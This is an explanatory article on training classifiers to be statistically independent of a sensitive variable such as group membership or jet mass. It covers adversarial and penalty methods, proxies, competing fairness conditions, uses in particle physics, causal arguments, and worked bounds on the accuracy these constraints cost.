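# Training classifiers to be statistically independent of a sensitive variable, and what it costs in accuracy

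## What the method does and why deleting the variable is not enough

A classifier is a rule that sorts cases into categories, and in machine learning a computer fits the rule to past examples. A bank might use one to predict which applicants will repay a loan, and a physicist might use one to distinguish the debris of a rare particle from that of ordinary collisions. Sometimes the people who build a classifier want its output to carry no information about a particular variable, such as an applicant's sex or a particle's mass. They can add a penalty for dependence to the quantity that training minimises, or they can train a second model, the adversary, to predict the variable from the classifier's output while training the classifier to make those predictions fail. Both methods usually reduce accuracy somewhat. Leaving the variable out of the data is easier, but it mostly does not work.

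### Scores, labels and loss

The inputs, X, are what the decision maker knows about a case beforehand, such as income or credit history. The label, Y, is the outcome to predict, and here it is always 1 (the applicant repaid) or 0 (the applicant did not). The sensitive variable, Z, is what the output should not depend on. The classifier computes a numerical score, S, from X, and the decision maker accepts everyone who scores above a threshold and refuses everyone below it.

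The best possible score for a given set of inputs is the share of cases with those inputs that have label 1. *Classification*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook on fairness in machine learning, shows that accepting when this share exceeds one half minimizes errors. A lender who loses more by making a bad loan than by refusing a good one would use a higher threshold.

Nobody knows those shares exactly, so training approximates them by minimizing a loss, a formula that measures how far the score for each example is from its label. A common choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the score gave to the true label. A score of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11 if the label is 1, and about 2.3 if it is 0. The training software averages the loss over a batch of examples, slightly changes every adjustable number in the model in the direction that lowers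 the average, and repeats this many thousands of times. Z has no special role in the formula, so training will produce a score that depends on Z if that lowers the loss.

### Independence and correlation

S and Z are independent when the scores have the same distribution whatever the value of Z:

P(S = s | Z = z) = P(S = s | Z = z′) for all s, z and z′.

Learning someone's score then leaves a guess about Z exactly where it was. A decision maker who applies one threshold to everybody will also accept the same share of every group, wherever the threshold lies. (For decisions, this is demographic parity; equalized odds asks for the same independence only among people with the same label.)

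Zero correlation is a much weaker condition than independence. Pearson's coefficient, the usual measure of correlation, measures how well a straight line relates two variables, and it can be zero for variables that depend on each other in some other way (Kasieczka and Shih, 2020, *DisCo Fever*). Suppose that everyone in group 0 scores 0.5, while in group 1 half the people score 0.1 and the other half 0.9. The average is 0.5 in both groups, so the correlation between score and group is zero, but a threshold of 0.7 accepts nobody from group 0 and half of group 1.

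The same thing can happen with a continuous variable. Suppose a sample has equal numbers of jets (narrow sprays of particles seen in physics detectors) with masses of 60, 80 and 100 GeV, and a classifier scores them 0.2, 0.8 and 0.2 respectively. The score's rise from 60 to 80 GeV cancels its fall from 80 to 100 GeV, so its correlation with mass is zero, yet a threshold of 0.5 keeps only the 80 GeV jets. Zero correlation guarantees independence only when both variables have two values, as with a yes-or-no decision and two groups. Training a score to have zero correlation with a sensitive variable may therefore leave it strongly dependent on that variable.

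### The general recipe

Training for independence keeps the ordinary loss and adds a second term:

total loss = classification loss + λ × D(S, Z)

D is a measure of the dependence between the score S and the sensitive variable Z. The penalty weight λ sets how heavily dependence counts relative to classification error, and λ = 0 gives ordinary training. Penalty methods compute D directly from the scores and the values of Z in each batch. Kasieczka and Shih, for example, use distance correlation, which is zero only when S and Z are independent. Adversarial methods estimate D indirectly by training a second model, the adversary, to predict Z from S while the classifier trains. D is then the adversary's loss with the sign reversed, up to a constant.

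The first term is necessary because a score that is the same for everybody is independent of every variable. Edwards and Storkey (2015) note in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary* that minimising dependence alone has this trivial solution.

Both versions need a value of Z for each training example, although the finished classifier need not take Z as an input. Lenders rarely observe race, so they usually use a person's surname and address to estimate the probability that the person belongs to a given group. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026), a paper by an employee of the lender Upstart, describes this practice.

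### Deleting the variable

Deleting Z from the inputs, known as fairness through unawareness or fairness through blindness, is not enough because other inputs, called proxies, carry information about Z. *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell, 2018) illustrates this with a made-up population small enough to work out by hand.

The sensitive variable Z is a person's group, r, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Each person has a hidden quantity v, drawn from a normal distribution with mean r and variance 1. One can think of v as the person's true ability to repay, which is somewhat higher on average in group 1. Two noisy versions of v, called u and w, are drawn separately from a normal distribution with mean v and variance 1. The label is 1 when w is above 0. The classifier's only inputs are r and u.

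Given r and u, the best estimate of w is (u + r)/2, so the most accurate rule accepts when u + r is above 0. In group 0, u is centred on 0 and must exceed 0, so half the people pass. In group 1, u is centred on 1 and only has to exceed −1, so 92% pass. The gap is smaller in the labels, whose base rates are 50% and 76%. The rule widens it because being in group 1 moves many doubtful cases above the threshold, and the rule accepts all of them.

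With r deleted, the best rule using u alone accepts when u is above about −0.39. It accepts 61% of group 0 and 84% of group 1. The parity gap, the difference between these two rates, falls from 42 points to 23, which is still nearly as large as the gap in the labels. A gap remains because u tends to be higher in group 1. Guessing the group from u is right only 64% of the time, so u is not a strong proxy, but any single cut-off on u still accepts more of group 1 than of group 0.

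| Rule | Accepts, group 0 | Accepts, group 1 | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| u + r above 0 (most accurate) | 50% | 92% | 42 points |
| u above −0.39 (r deleted) | 61% | 84% | 23 points |
| u − r above −1 (trained for independence) | 76% | 76% | 0 |

The last row comes from the experiment of Zhang and colleagues. Without any constraint, their model gave u and r equal weights of 0.7. When they trained it against an adversary, the weights became 0.6 on u and −0.6 on r. The difference u − r has mean 0 and variance 2 in both groups, so a score that depends only on this difference is independent of r. Deleting r removes the only input that could have corrected for the proxy. If they had trained the same simple model for independence without r, its score could only have risen steadily with u, fallen steadily with u, or stayed constant, and only the constant score is independent of r.

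Real data contain many more proxies than this. Sharma lists ZIP codes, surnames and occupations. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025), a paper on data bias and the EU's AI Act, adds names on résumés and combinations of inputs, such as a person's browsing history. Combinations are the harder problem. In the textbook's example, a visit to pinterest.com is almost no evidence of whether an American visitor is a woman, but visits to many such sites are strong evidence. Suppose an input follows a normal distribution in each of two equally large groups, and the means differ by a fifth of a standard deviation. A guess of the group based on that input is right 54% of the time. With a hundred such inputs, independent of each other within each group, it is right 84% of the time, and with four hundred, almost 98%. Deleting Z has little effect on a model with that many inputs, because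 the model can rebuild Z from the rest.

Deleting the proxies too has two drawbacks, though some lenders do something similar. According to earlier interviews that Sharma cites, institutions keep green, yellow and red lists of variables. The first drawback is that an input can have a small overall correlation with group membership and still identify some members, as when a yes-or-no item is "no" for everyone outside the group and "yes" for a few people inside it. The second is that a proxy is often useful for the prediction as well, so removing it loses accuracy. In the made-up population, u is the proxy, and without u and r there is nothing left to predict from. Constraining the output avoids having to decide which inputs are acceptable.

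### Where the method came from

In *Building classifiers with independency constraints* (2009), Calders and colleagues posed the problem of training an accurate classifier whose predictions are independent of a given two-valued attribute, and proposed two ways to do it. They had in mind training data with unjustified dependencies, which might arise because different sources labelled the examples by different criteria or because the original decisions were biased. They also observed that reducing dependence reduces accuracy. Zhao and Gordon quote this observation in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (2019) and then prove a version of it.

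The adversary has a separate origin, which Edwards and Storkey trace to work by Jürgen Schmidhuber in 1991. Their immediate model was *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015). That paper deals with classifiers that train on one kind of data and then have to work on another, such as synthetic and real images, or film and book reviews. Ganin and colleagues trained a network's internal features so that one classifier could predict the label from them while a second could not tell which kind of data they came from. Edwards and Storkey adapted this method to fairness by replacing the kind of data with a person's group.

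Physicists had also been developing their own version. *uBoost* (Stevens and Williams, 2013) modified a standard method that builds a classifier from many small decision trees. It trained each new tree with extra weight on the signal events (the ones worth keeping) in regions where the classifier had so far accepted too few. In a simulated particle decay, this made the acceptance rate nearly uniform but slightly reduced overall performance. *New approaches for boosting to uniformity* (Rogozhnikov, Bukva and colleagues, 2014) developed further methods of this kind and listed avoiding false signal peaks in a mass distribution as one use.

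Louppe, Kagan and Cranmer (2016) combined the two lines of work in *Learning to Pivot with Adversarial Networks*. Their adversary takes only the classifier's score as input, and Z can be continuous. They also observed that Ganin's problem, the fairness problem and the physicists' problem are all the problem of finding an output whose distribution does not change with Z, which statisticians call a pivot.

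### Why physicists want it

At the Large Hadron Collider, a new heavy particle that decays into quarks may show up as a single jet. Ordinary collisions also produce vast numbers of jets, so physicists use a classifier to select the promising ones and then plot their masses. A new particle would appear as a bump at its mass, on top of a smooth background. Physicists do not trust their simulations to predict this background well enough, so they measure it on either side of the bump, in the sidebands, and interpolate to estimate how much of the bump is background.

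The interpolation works only if the classifier leaves the background smooth. But signal jets in the training data cluster around a particular mass, so an ordinarily trained classifier can separate the classes better by learning the mass. It then keeps background jets that have the signal's mass and rejects the others, as the threshold of 0.5 did with the three masses above. This leaves a bump in the background where a new particle would produce one. *Model-Agnostic Signal Discovery with Machine Learning* (2026) still treats such spurious excesses as a danger in current searches. Kasieczka and Shih write that removing the mass from the inputs may not help, because other inputs correlate with it.

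Shimmin, Sadowski and colleagues (2017), in *Decorrelated Jet Substructure Tagging using Adversarial Neural Networks*, kept the mass as one of eleven inputs instead of deleting it. They trained the classifier against an adversary that predicted the mass from the classifier's score. The resulting score was largely, but not entirely, independent of mass. The classifier separated signal from background slightly worse than a conventional network. But once they allowed for uncertainty about the amount of background, it was considerably better at establishing that a new particle exists, which is the goal of the search.

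The practice is now routine. Most of the jet classifiers described in *Performance of heavy-flavour jet identification in Lorentz-boosted topologies in proton-proton collisions* (CMS Collaboration, 2025) have scores designed to be uncorrelated with mass. CMS, which runs one of the collider's large detectors, sometimes reduces the dependence on mass without a penalty or an adversary. *Particle transformers for identifying Lorentz-boosted Higgs bosons* (CMS Collaboration, 2026) describes a newer classifier trained on simulated signals with many different masses, so that no single mass marked a jet as signal. CMS found that this classifier depended less on mass than an older one trained with an adversary.

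Both fields use the same mathematics, but for different reasons. In physics, independence is a means to an end, as Shimmin and colleagues state explicitly, and a physicist can check whether the lost accuracy was worth it by computing the chance of a discovery. In lending or hiring, equal treatment of groups is often the goal itself, and there is no comparable calculation of how much accuracy it is worth. Physicists also tend to require independence only among background jets, because those are what they have to estimate. Lenders have no similarly clear basis for deciding which people the independence should cover.

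## Choosing which independence to require

Before training, someone has to decide in which groups the score should be independent of the sensitive variable Z. A lender might require independence among all applicants, separately among those who would repay and those who would default, or only among those who would repay. These conditions let the classifier keep different information, and some are incompatible. The choice depends on law, ethics and how the data were generated.

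### Three conditions

Demographic parity requires the score S to be independent of the sensitive variable Z across the whole population, written S ⊥ Z. The score may keep any information about the label that is unrelated to Z, but must lose the rest. If 40% of one group and 80% of another repay their loans, even a classifier that predicted every repayment correctly would violate this condition. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) raise this objection and another in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. A lender could select applicants carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, and still satisfy demographic parity by accepting the same share of each. This can happen unintentionally, because a classifier with little training data on a group will select badly in that group.

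Their alternative is equalized odds, which asks for independence among people with the same label:

P(S = s | Y = y, Z = z) = P(S = s | Y = y, Z = z′) for y = 0 and y = 1,

or S ⊥ Z | Y for short. The score may now differ between groups to the extent that the labels do, so a perfect classifier always passes. But the classifier cannot use group membership as a stand-in for the label. People who go on to repay must have the same distribution of scores in every group, and so must people who go on to default.

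Hardt and colleagues also define a weaker condition, equality of opportunity, which covers only the people with label 1:

P(S = s | Y = 1, Z = z) = P(S = s | Y = 1, Z = z′).

Applicants who would repay then get loans equally often in every group, and the classifier may keep any difference among those who would default.

Physicists usually want independence among the cases with label 0, or S ⊥ Z | Y = 0. Kasieczka and Shih, for example, compute their penalty only from the background jets in each batch. They note that independence from mass guarantees a smooth background but isn't necessary for one. Requiring independence among all jets would make little sense. Signal jets cluster around one mass, so a score with the same distribution at every mass could not be high for most signal jets and low for most background jets. The result would also depend on the mix of jets in the simulation. Kasieczka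 and Shih trained on 250,000 signal jets and 110,000 background jets, whereas in real collisions background jets far outnumber signal jets. Other searches may need more than independence among background jets. *Interaction networks for the identification of boosted H→bb̄ decays* (2019), which covers jets from Higgs bosons, also calls for some independence from mass among signal jets.

### Two rules for the same applicants

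Suppose that 100 people from each of two groups apply for a loan, and that two rules each accept 110 of the 200.

| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 40 | 80 |
| Would default | 60 | 20 |
| Rule A accepts, of those who would repay | 30 (75%) | 60 (75%) |
| Rule A accepts, of those who would default | 15 (25%) | 5 (25%) |
| Rule A accepts in all | 45 | 65 |
| Rule B accepts, of those who would repay | 34 (85%) | 52 (65%) |
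| Rule B accepts, of those who would default | 21 (35%) | 3 (15%) |
| Rule B accepts in all | 55 | 55 |

Rule A meets equalized odds but has a parity gap of 20 points. Rule B meets demographic parity, but someone who would repay has an 85% chance of a loan in group 0 and only 65% in group 1. Rule B also makes 58 mistakes, against 50 for rule A. If rule A accepted ten defaulters in group 1 instead of five, it would still satisfy equality of opportunity but not equalized odds.

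No useful rule can meet both equalized odds and demographic parity when base rates differ. Under equalized odds, the groups share a true positive rate t and a false positive rate f. A group with base rate p then has an acceptance rate of f + (t − f)p, so the parity gap is the size of

(t − f) × (p₁ − p₀).

For rule A this is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. It is zero only if the base rates are equal or if t = f, in which case the rule accepts future defaulters as often as future repayers. Since t − f is never more than 1, the gap cannot exceed the difference in base rates. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (Zhao, Coston and colleagues, 2019) proves this bound. Equalized odds therefore prevents a rule from widening the gap in the labels, which the most accurate rule in the made-up population did.

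### The conflict with calibration

People who use scores often want calibration within groups as well:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, Z = z) = s.

If scores are calibrated within each group, 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 have label 1, whichever group they belong to. Without this calibration, anyone reading the scores has a reason to interpret them differently for different groups. Ordinary training tends to give roughly calibrated scores in each group if the inputs reveal the group, but imposing equalized odds afterward usually makes the scores miscalibrated.

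The conflict became public through COMPAS, a tool American courts have used to estimate a defendant's risk of being arrested again. Critics found that African-American defendants were more often wrongly rated high risk, while white defendants were more often wrongly rated low risk. Others replied that the scores were equally well calibrated for both groups. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved that a score can meet both standards only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have the same base rate.

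The reason takes a few lines of algebra. Suppose that a score is calibrated in both groups. Suppose also that people with label 1 have the same average score, a, in both groups, and people with label 0 have the same average score, b. (Equalized odds implies this, because it equalizes the whole distributions.) Calibration makes the average score of a group equal to its base rate p, so

p = ap + b(1 − p), which is the same as p(1 − a + b) = b.

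If the equation holds for two different values of p, then 1 − a + b must be 0, so b = 0 and a = 1. Everyone with label 1 therefore scores 1, and everyone else scores 0.

Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that even approximately meeting these conditions requires near-perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. *On Fairness and Calibration* (2017) reports that the conflict persists even if only a weighted sum of the two error rates has to match across groups. Calibration also conflicts with demographic parity when base rates differ, because calibration makes each group's average score equal its base rate, while demographic parity requires the averages to be the same.

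*A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) requires scores to be calibrated, but requires equal error rates only of the decisions made by applying a threshold to them. Both conditions can then hold. Under rule A, for example, 67% of accepted applicants repay in group 0 and 92% in group 1, while 18% and 57% of refused applicants would have repaid. If the lender uses these four percentages as scores, they are calibrated within each group, and a single threshold of 60% reproduces rule A, which meets equalized odds. However, each score reveals the applicant's group.

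### Score, decision or representation

A condition on the decision covers only one threshold, so a gap between groups may appear if the lender later raises it. A condition on the score covers every threshold and any other rule that uses the score alone, as Hardt and colleagues point out for equalized odds. The guarantee no longer holds if a loan officer also considers the applicant's address or sets a separate threshold for each group.

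The score is also easier to constrain during training than the decision. The decision changes only when the score crosses the threshold, so small changes to the model usually don't affect it, and training has no gradient to follow. Zhang and colleagues therefore give their adversary the continuous output.

One can also constrain a neural network's representation, the internal features from which it computes its score. If the representation is independent of Z, so is everything computed from it alone, because processing data cannot add information about Z. This also holds among cases with the same label. Zhao, Coston and colleagues train one adversary on the cases with label 0 and another on those with label 1. They prove that if the representation has the same distribution in both groups within each label, every classifier built on it meets equalized odds. In principle, an organisation could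 hand such a representation to people it does not trust.

But the guarantee holds only for the population and the label that the developer used. In *Impossibility results for fair representations*, Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021) prove that no representation guarantees demographic parity in every population, unless it allows only classifiers that accept everyone or no one. Any other classifier accepts some kind of applicant from one group and refuses some kind from the other. In a population of only those two kinds, the groups' acceptance rates differ by 100 percentage points. Real populations differ less from the training data, but the applicants at one branch of a bank are still unlikely to match it exactly.

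A representation that guarantees equalized odds for one label can lose that guarantee when used to predict another. Lechner and colleagues show that no representation can both allow accurate prediction of two different labels and guarantee equalized odds for each, unless the groups have equal base rates for each label. Features prepared for predicting repayment may therefore violate equalized odds when used to predict job performance, even among the same people.

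A fair score also doesn't require the representation to be independent of Z. In the made-up population, a layer that still holds u and r separately would fail the test, but the final score passes because it depends only on u − r. *DISCO* (Kavak, Wolf and Wachinger, 2026) constrains only the final output and lets the inner layers use Z if that helps remove its influence. A developer who will use the classifier for a single purpose has little reason to require an independent representation.

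### The causal argument for conditioning on the label

Kavak and colleagues also give a causal reason for preferring S ⊥ Z | Y when the label causes the inputs. For example, Alzheimer's disease changes the brain, and a classifier predicts the disease from a brain scan. Older people have the disease more often, and their brains also look different for other reasons, so the classifier may learn to recognise age instead of disease.

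In Kavak and colleagues' model, the disease should influence the score by changing the scan directly, which they call the stable effect. The disease and the score can also be related through a common cause such as age, or through how the data were collected. Hospital records, for instance, can link a disease to an unrelated risk factor because either may bring a person to hospital. A third possibility is a mediator, which the disease affects and which in turn affects the scan. For example, the disease might make patients move more in the scanner and blur the image. Here Z stands for all the common causes, selection-related variables and mediators, and they assume that the developer has observed all of them.

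A classifier is causally stable if none of these other connections contributes to the effect of the disease on the score. The main theorem is that S ⊥ Z | Y guarantees causal stability.

The proof is easiest to follow for a common cause. Imagine that healthy people caught the disease, and compare their scores with those of actual patients. Everyone in the comparison is now ill, so any remaining difference comes from age. It equals

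Σ P(S = s | Y = 1, Z = z) × [P(Z = z | Y = 0) − P(Z = z | Y = 1)],

where the sum runs over all ages z. Suppose that 80% of patients and 30% of healthy people are old, and that the classifier gives a high score to 90% of old patients and 50% of young ones. Then 82% of patients score high, but only 62% of the healthy people would do so if they fell ill. The 20 points between them are due to age.

If S ⊥ Z | Y, patients with the same Y have the same chance of a high score at every age, so we can factor that chance out of the sum. The remaining sum is the total of one probability distribution minus the total of another, which is 1 − 1 = 0. The proof for mediators has the same form.

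Demographic parity would be a poor choice for a classifier that detects a disease more common in older people. A score with the same distribution at every age would have to miss older patients or raise false alarms about younger people.

A constant score meets this condition too, so a causally stable classifier is not necessarily useful. Kavak and colleagues also prove that, among classifiers that meet the condition, the one that fits the labels best has the largest stable effect. Once the other effects are zero, the whole difference in scores between patients and healthy people is the stable effect, so a better fit can only increase it. In practice, they penalise dependence using an estimate of conditional distance correlation. A penalty rarely removes dependence completely, so the trained classifier will usually only approximate the one described in the theorems.

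The argument also needs overlap:

P(Z = z | Y = y) > 0 for every z and y.

Every value of Z must occur with every label. Kavak and colleagues give the example of bird photographs, in which waterbirds usually appear against water. At least a few must appear on land, or no method can separate the bird from the background. Without this overlap, requiring S ⊥ Z | Y may not constrain the score. If every patient were old and every healthy person young, age would not vary among people with the same label. Any score would then satisfy the condition, even one that measured only age, and the penalty would be zero throughout training. Counting the cases for each combination of Z and Y before training reveals this problem.

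Unobserved common causes weaken the guarantee. If two hospitals use different scanners and one treats more patients with the disease, the score may depend on the scanner. The penalty cannot remove that dependence if nobody recorded which scanner took each image. Kavak and colleagues argue that constraining the known variables is then still the best option, unless the inputs contain good proxies for the hidden variable. In that case, other causal methods may help.

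They tested this on artificial images of shapes, where they could change one property at a time. The network had to tell large shapes from small ones, and the shape's horizontal and vertical positions were misleading clues. Changing either position strongly affected an ordinary network. Training with both positions as Z almost removed the effect. Training with only the horizontal position substantially reduced the effect of both, but did not remove it. The improvement for the vertical position is encouraging, though the theorem does not guarantee it.

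Some mediators are legitimate and should stay out of Z. For example, Alzheimer's disease shrinks parts of the brain. The shrinkage visible in the scan is a mediator in the model, but a doctor would want the classifier to use it. If the developer leaves it out of Z, the theorem still applies to the remaining variables. The developer can't tell from the data alone which mediators are legitimate, so the decision requires knowledge of the subject.

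### When the inputs cause the label

Much of lending does not fit this model, because inputs such as income and existing debts affect the label, which is whether someone repays. In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) start from a stricter aim, that an individual's score should be the same as it would have been if their Z had been different. They work out what this aim implies when the inputs cause the label and when the label causes the inputs.

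When the label causes the inputs, this aim implies S ⊥ Z | Y, in agreement with Kavak and colleagues. When the inputs cause the label and a common cause links Z to the label, it implies S ⊥ Z. If the link instead comes from how cases entered the data, and Z otherwise adds nothing real to the prediction, it again implies S ⊥ Z | Y. Veitch and colleagues warn that enforcing the wrong condition may fail to remove Z's influence or discard useful information.

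However, meeting the right condition does not guarantee the stricter aim of keeping each person's score the same. Suppose half of all patients would score 0.9 if young and 0.1 if old, and the other half the reverse. The scores have the same distribution at every age, but every patient's score depends on age. Kavak and colleagues can prove that their condition is sufficient because their aim, causal stability, is weaker and concerns only the distribution of scores.

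Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, apply the stricter aim to protected groups. They assume that group membership does not affect the true outcome, and that any association in the data comes from a flaw in how the data arose. They then connect three such flaws to three conditions:

- Police may record more of one group's crimes although its members offend no more often. The aim is then equivalent to demographic parity.
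- Laboratory results exist only for people who had a test, and both illness and wealth make a test more likely. The aim is then equivalent to equalized odds.
- A bank has data only on its own customers, and both people's finances and their group affect whether they become customers. The aim is then equivalent to calibration.

These equivalences depend on the assumed causal structure being correct, which the usual fairness statistics cannot confirm. Hardt and colleagues proved that situations with different causal structures can produce the same joint distribution of score, label and Z. A lender therefore cannot tell from those three variables alone which condition is appropriate, and has to find out how the data came about.

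### From the situation to the condition

Several rows of this guide may apply to the same classifier. If the base rates differ, the developer may have to choose between those rows.

| Situation | Condition |
|---|---|
| The labels miss or exaggerate outcomes more in one group, and the true outcome does not depend on Z | Demographic parity |
| The inputs cause the label, and a common cause links the label to Z | Demographic parity |
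| The label causes the inputs, as a disease changes a scan, and there is overlap | Equalized odds |
| Both the label and Z affected which cases entered the data | Equalized odds |
| The main concern is refusing people who deserve acceptance | Equality of opportunity |
| A physicist has to estimate the background from its mass distribution | Independence among background cases only |
| People will read the score as a probability | Calibration within groups, without training for independence if base rates differ |

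## Estimating the accuracy cost before training

Before training a classifier under a chosen condition, a developer can estimate how much accuracy the condition will take away. The base rates alone give a lower bound on the loss, which is quick to calculate but often far too low. With the probabilities from an ordinary, unconstrained classifier, the developer can do better and estimate the whole trade-off frontier, which is the set of classifiers that cannot be made more accurate without also becoming more dependent on the sensitive variable Z.

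### Why there is a cost at all

If Z, or something correlated with it, helps predict the label, a classifier whose output is independent of Z has to give up some of that predictive information. How much it gives up depends on what else the inputs contain.

Sometimes a classifier that is independent of the sensitive variable Z cannot use its input to predict the label at all. Suppose a lender knows only whether applicants own their homes, and that 30% of group 0 and 60% of group 1 do. The lender accepts owners with probability a and renters with probability b. The groups' acceptance rates are then 0.3a + 0.7b and 0.6a + 0.4b, which differ by 0.3(a − b). Demographic parity therefore requires a = b, so the lender has to ignore home ownership, however well it predicts repayment. Zamani, Changizi and colleagues (2025) give the general version in *Information-Theoretic Fairness with A Bounded Statistical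 Parity Constraint*. If the probabilities of each value of Z given each value of the input form an invertible matrix, then anything computed from the input alone that is independent of Z is also independent of the label.

Relaxing the condition slightly lets the classifier use some of the information again. With a permitted gap of 3 points, the lender can accept owners 10 points more often than renters. Real inputs also take far more values than Z does, so the classifier can usually still use much of their information even at exact parity.

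### A lower bound from the base rates

Zhao and Gordon proved that, under demographic parity, the error rates of two groups must add up to at least the difference between their base rates. The proof uses only the triangle inequality. For each group, let p be the base rate, q the share the classifier accepts, and e the share it gets wrong.

Start inside one group. Every error is either a false positive, which adds one person to the accepted, or a false negative, which removes one. So q − p equals the share of false positives minus the share of false negatives, while e equals their sum. A difference between two non-negative numbers is never larger than their sum, which gives

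|q − p| ≤ e.

Now compare the groups. The distance from p₀ to p₁ is at most the length of a detour through q₀ and q₁:

|p₁ − p₀| ≤ |p₀ − q₀| + |q₀ − q₁| + |q₁ − p₁| ≤ e₀ + |q₀ − q₁| + e₁.

The middle term is the parity gap. Moving it to the other side gives the version for approximate parity:

e₀ + e₁ ≥ |p₁ − p₀| − parity gap.

At exact parity, the two groups' error rates must sum to at least the difference in their base rates. This holds for any model or training method, because the proof assumes nothing about either.

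Zhao and Gordon used the Adult data, a set of American census records from 1994 that much of this literature uses. The task is to predict whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year. In their version of the data, 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women do. If a classifier's predictions are independent of sex, its error rates for men and women must sum to at least the difference between those figures, 19.7%, so at least one of the error rates must be 9.8% or more.

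The overall error rate weights each sex by its share of the data, which is 0.673 for men and 0.327 for women. The cheapest way to reach a sum of 0.197 is to make every mistake about women, which gives

0.327 × 0.197 = 0.064.

Even if income were perfectly predictable, parity would lower accuracy by at least 6.4 points. A classifier could achieve this minimum by classifying every man correctly, accepting every high-earning woman, and accepting enough low-earning women to raise the women's rate to 31%. Making all the mistakes on men instead would reduce accuracy by 13.3 points. Overall accuracy can therefore seem acceptable even when the errors fall on the smaller group, as Zhao and Gordon also point out. If the developer tolerates a parity gap of 5 points, the minimum sum of the two groups' error rates falls to 0.147 and the minimum overall loss to 4.8 points.

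The bound counts only the errors needed to equalize the acceptance rates. Real classifiers make many others, because income is not perfectly predictable. An ordinary network that Zhao and Gordon trained without constraints had error rates summing to 0.275, already above the bound of 0.197. We therefore can't tell from the bound whether parity would reduce that network's accuracy.

A second version of the bound applies to representations. It replaces the parity gap with the total variation distance between the groups' features, which is the largest difference between the groups in the probability of any set of feature values. If an organisation makes its features indistinguishable between groups, the full bound applies to every label that anyone later predicts from them, including labels for which nobody wanted parity.

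### The exact cost in the made-up population

We can calculate the accuracy cost exactly for the made-up population described at the start. Within each group r, the input u and the quantity w that decides the label are jointly normal with a correlation of one half, so we can use the normal distribution to calculate the probability that a rule based on u agrees with the label.

The most accurate rule accepts when u + r is above 0. It correctly classifies 66.7% of group 0 and 77.6% of group 1, or 72.1% overall. The most accurate rule that satisfies demographic parity accepts when u − r is above −1. It accepts 76% of each group and correctly classifies 62.7% of group 0 and 74.7% of group 1, or 68.7% overall. Parity lowers overall accuracy by 3.4 points, and accuracy falls in both groups, including the one whose acceptance rate rises.

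The base rates are 50% and 76%, so under parity the two groups' error rates must sum to at least 0.26. They actually sum to 0.63 under parity, compared with 0.56 under the most accurate rule. The bound therefore shows only that overall error under parity is at least 13%, while the actual figure is 31%, compared with 28% under the most accurate rule.

### The best fair classifier

The rule u − r above −1 is an example of a general pattern. For most of the usual conditions, the most accurate classifier that meets the condition computes each person's probability of a positive label and applies a different threshold to each group. Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, take this result from earlier work and build on it. (Their first author is not the Upstart employee cited earlier.)

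Let η be the probability that a person has label 1, given the classifier's inputs. Refusing this person is a mistake with probability η, and accepting is a mistake with probability 1 − η, so accepting instead of refusing changes the expected number of errors by 1 − 2η. With no constraint, the most accurate rule is to accept whenever this change is negative, which happens when η is above one half.

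Now charge λ for each unit of parity gap, and suppose that group 1 has the higher acceptance rate. Accepting one more person from group 1 widens the gap, and accepting one more from group 0 narrows it. The effect of one person on a group's rate is larger when the group is small, in proportion to 1/π, where π is the group's share of the population. Accepting someone from group 1 is therefore worthwhile only if

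1 − 2η + λ/π₁ < 0.

For group 0 the charge becomes a credit, and the sign of λ changes. Solving for η gives the two thresholds:

- group 0: accept when η is above 1/2 − λ/(2π₀)
- group 1: accept when η is above 1/2 + λ/(2π₁)

One raises λ from zero until the parity gap is as small as required. This λ is the penalty weight from the general recipe, with the error rate as the classification loss and the parity gap as the measure of dependence.

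Under equality of opportunity, only people with label 1 count towards the gap, so a person's effect on it is proportional to η. The condition for group 1 becomes 1 − 2η + λη/π₁₁ < 0, where π₁₁ is the share of the whole population that is in group 1 and has label 1. The threshold is then 1/(2 − λ/π₁₁). For group 0, the minus sign in the threshold becomes a plus.

In the made-up population, raising λ traces out the frontier for demographic parity:

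| Threshold on η, group 0 | Threshold on η, group 1 | Parity gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 42 points | 72.1% |
| 42% | 58% | 22 points | 71.3% |
| 38% | 62% | 11 points | 70.2% |
| 34% | 66% | 0 | 68.7% |

Roughly halving the gap lowers accuracy by 0.8 points, and removing the rest lowers it by another 2.6. The first people whose decisions change have predicted probabilities close to 50%, so deciding them the other way barely lowers accuracy. Later changes affect people about whom the classifier was more confident. Because the groups here are equally large, λ is both the distance of each threshold from one half and the rate at which accuracy falls as the gap narrows. At exact parity λ is 0.16, so removing the last point of the gap lowers accuracy by 0.16 points.

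Deleting r from the inputs gives a gap of 23 points and an accuracy of 71.3%, which is almost on this frontier. In this population, the deletion efficiently removes about half of the gap but cannot reduce it further.

These estimates assume that the classifier is allowed to treat the groups differently. Without r as an input, the simple model that Zhang and colleagues trained could reach parity only by giving everyone the same score. The best constant decision is to accept everyone, which is correct 63.0% of the time. For a classifier that is not allowed to use Z, the frontier is therefore an upper bound on accuracy, and the classifier can fall well short of it.

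### Estimating the frontier from probabilities

The thresholds depend on the inputs only through η and the group sizes. Sharma and colleagues therefore estimate the frontier from a list of each person's group and probability of a positive label, without using the inputs themselves or doing any constrained training.

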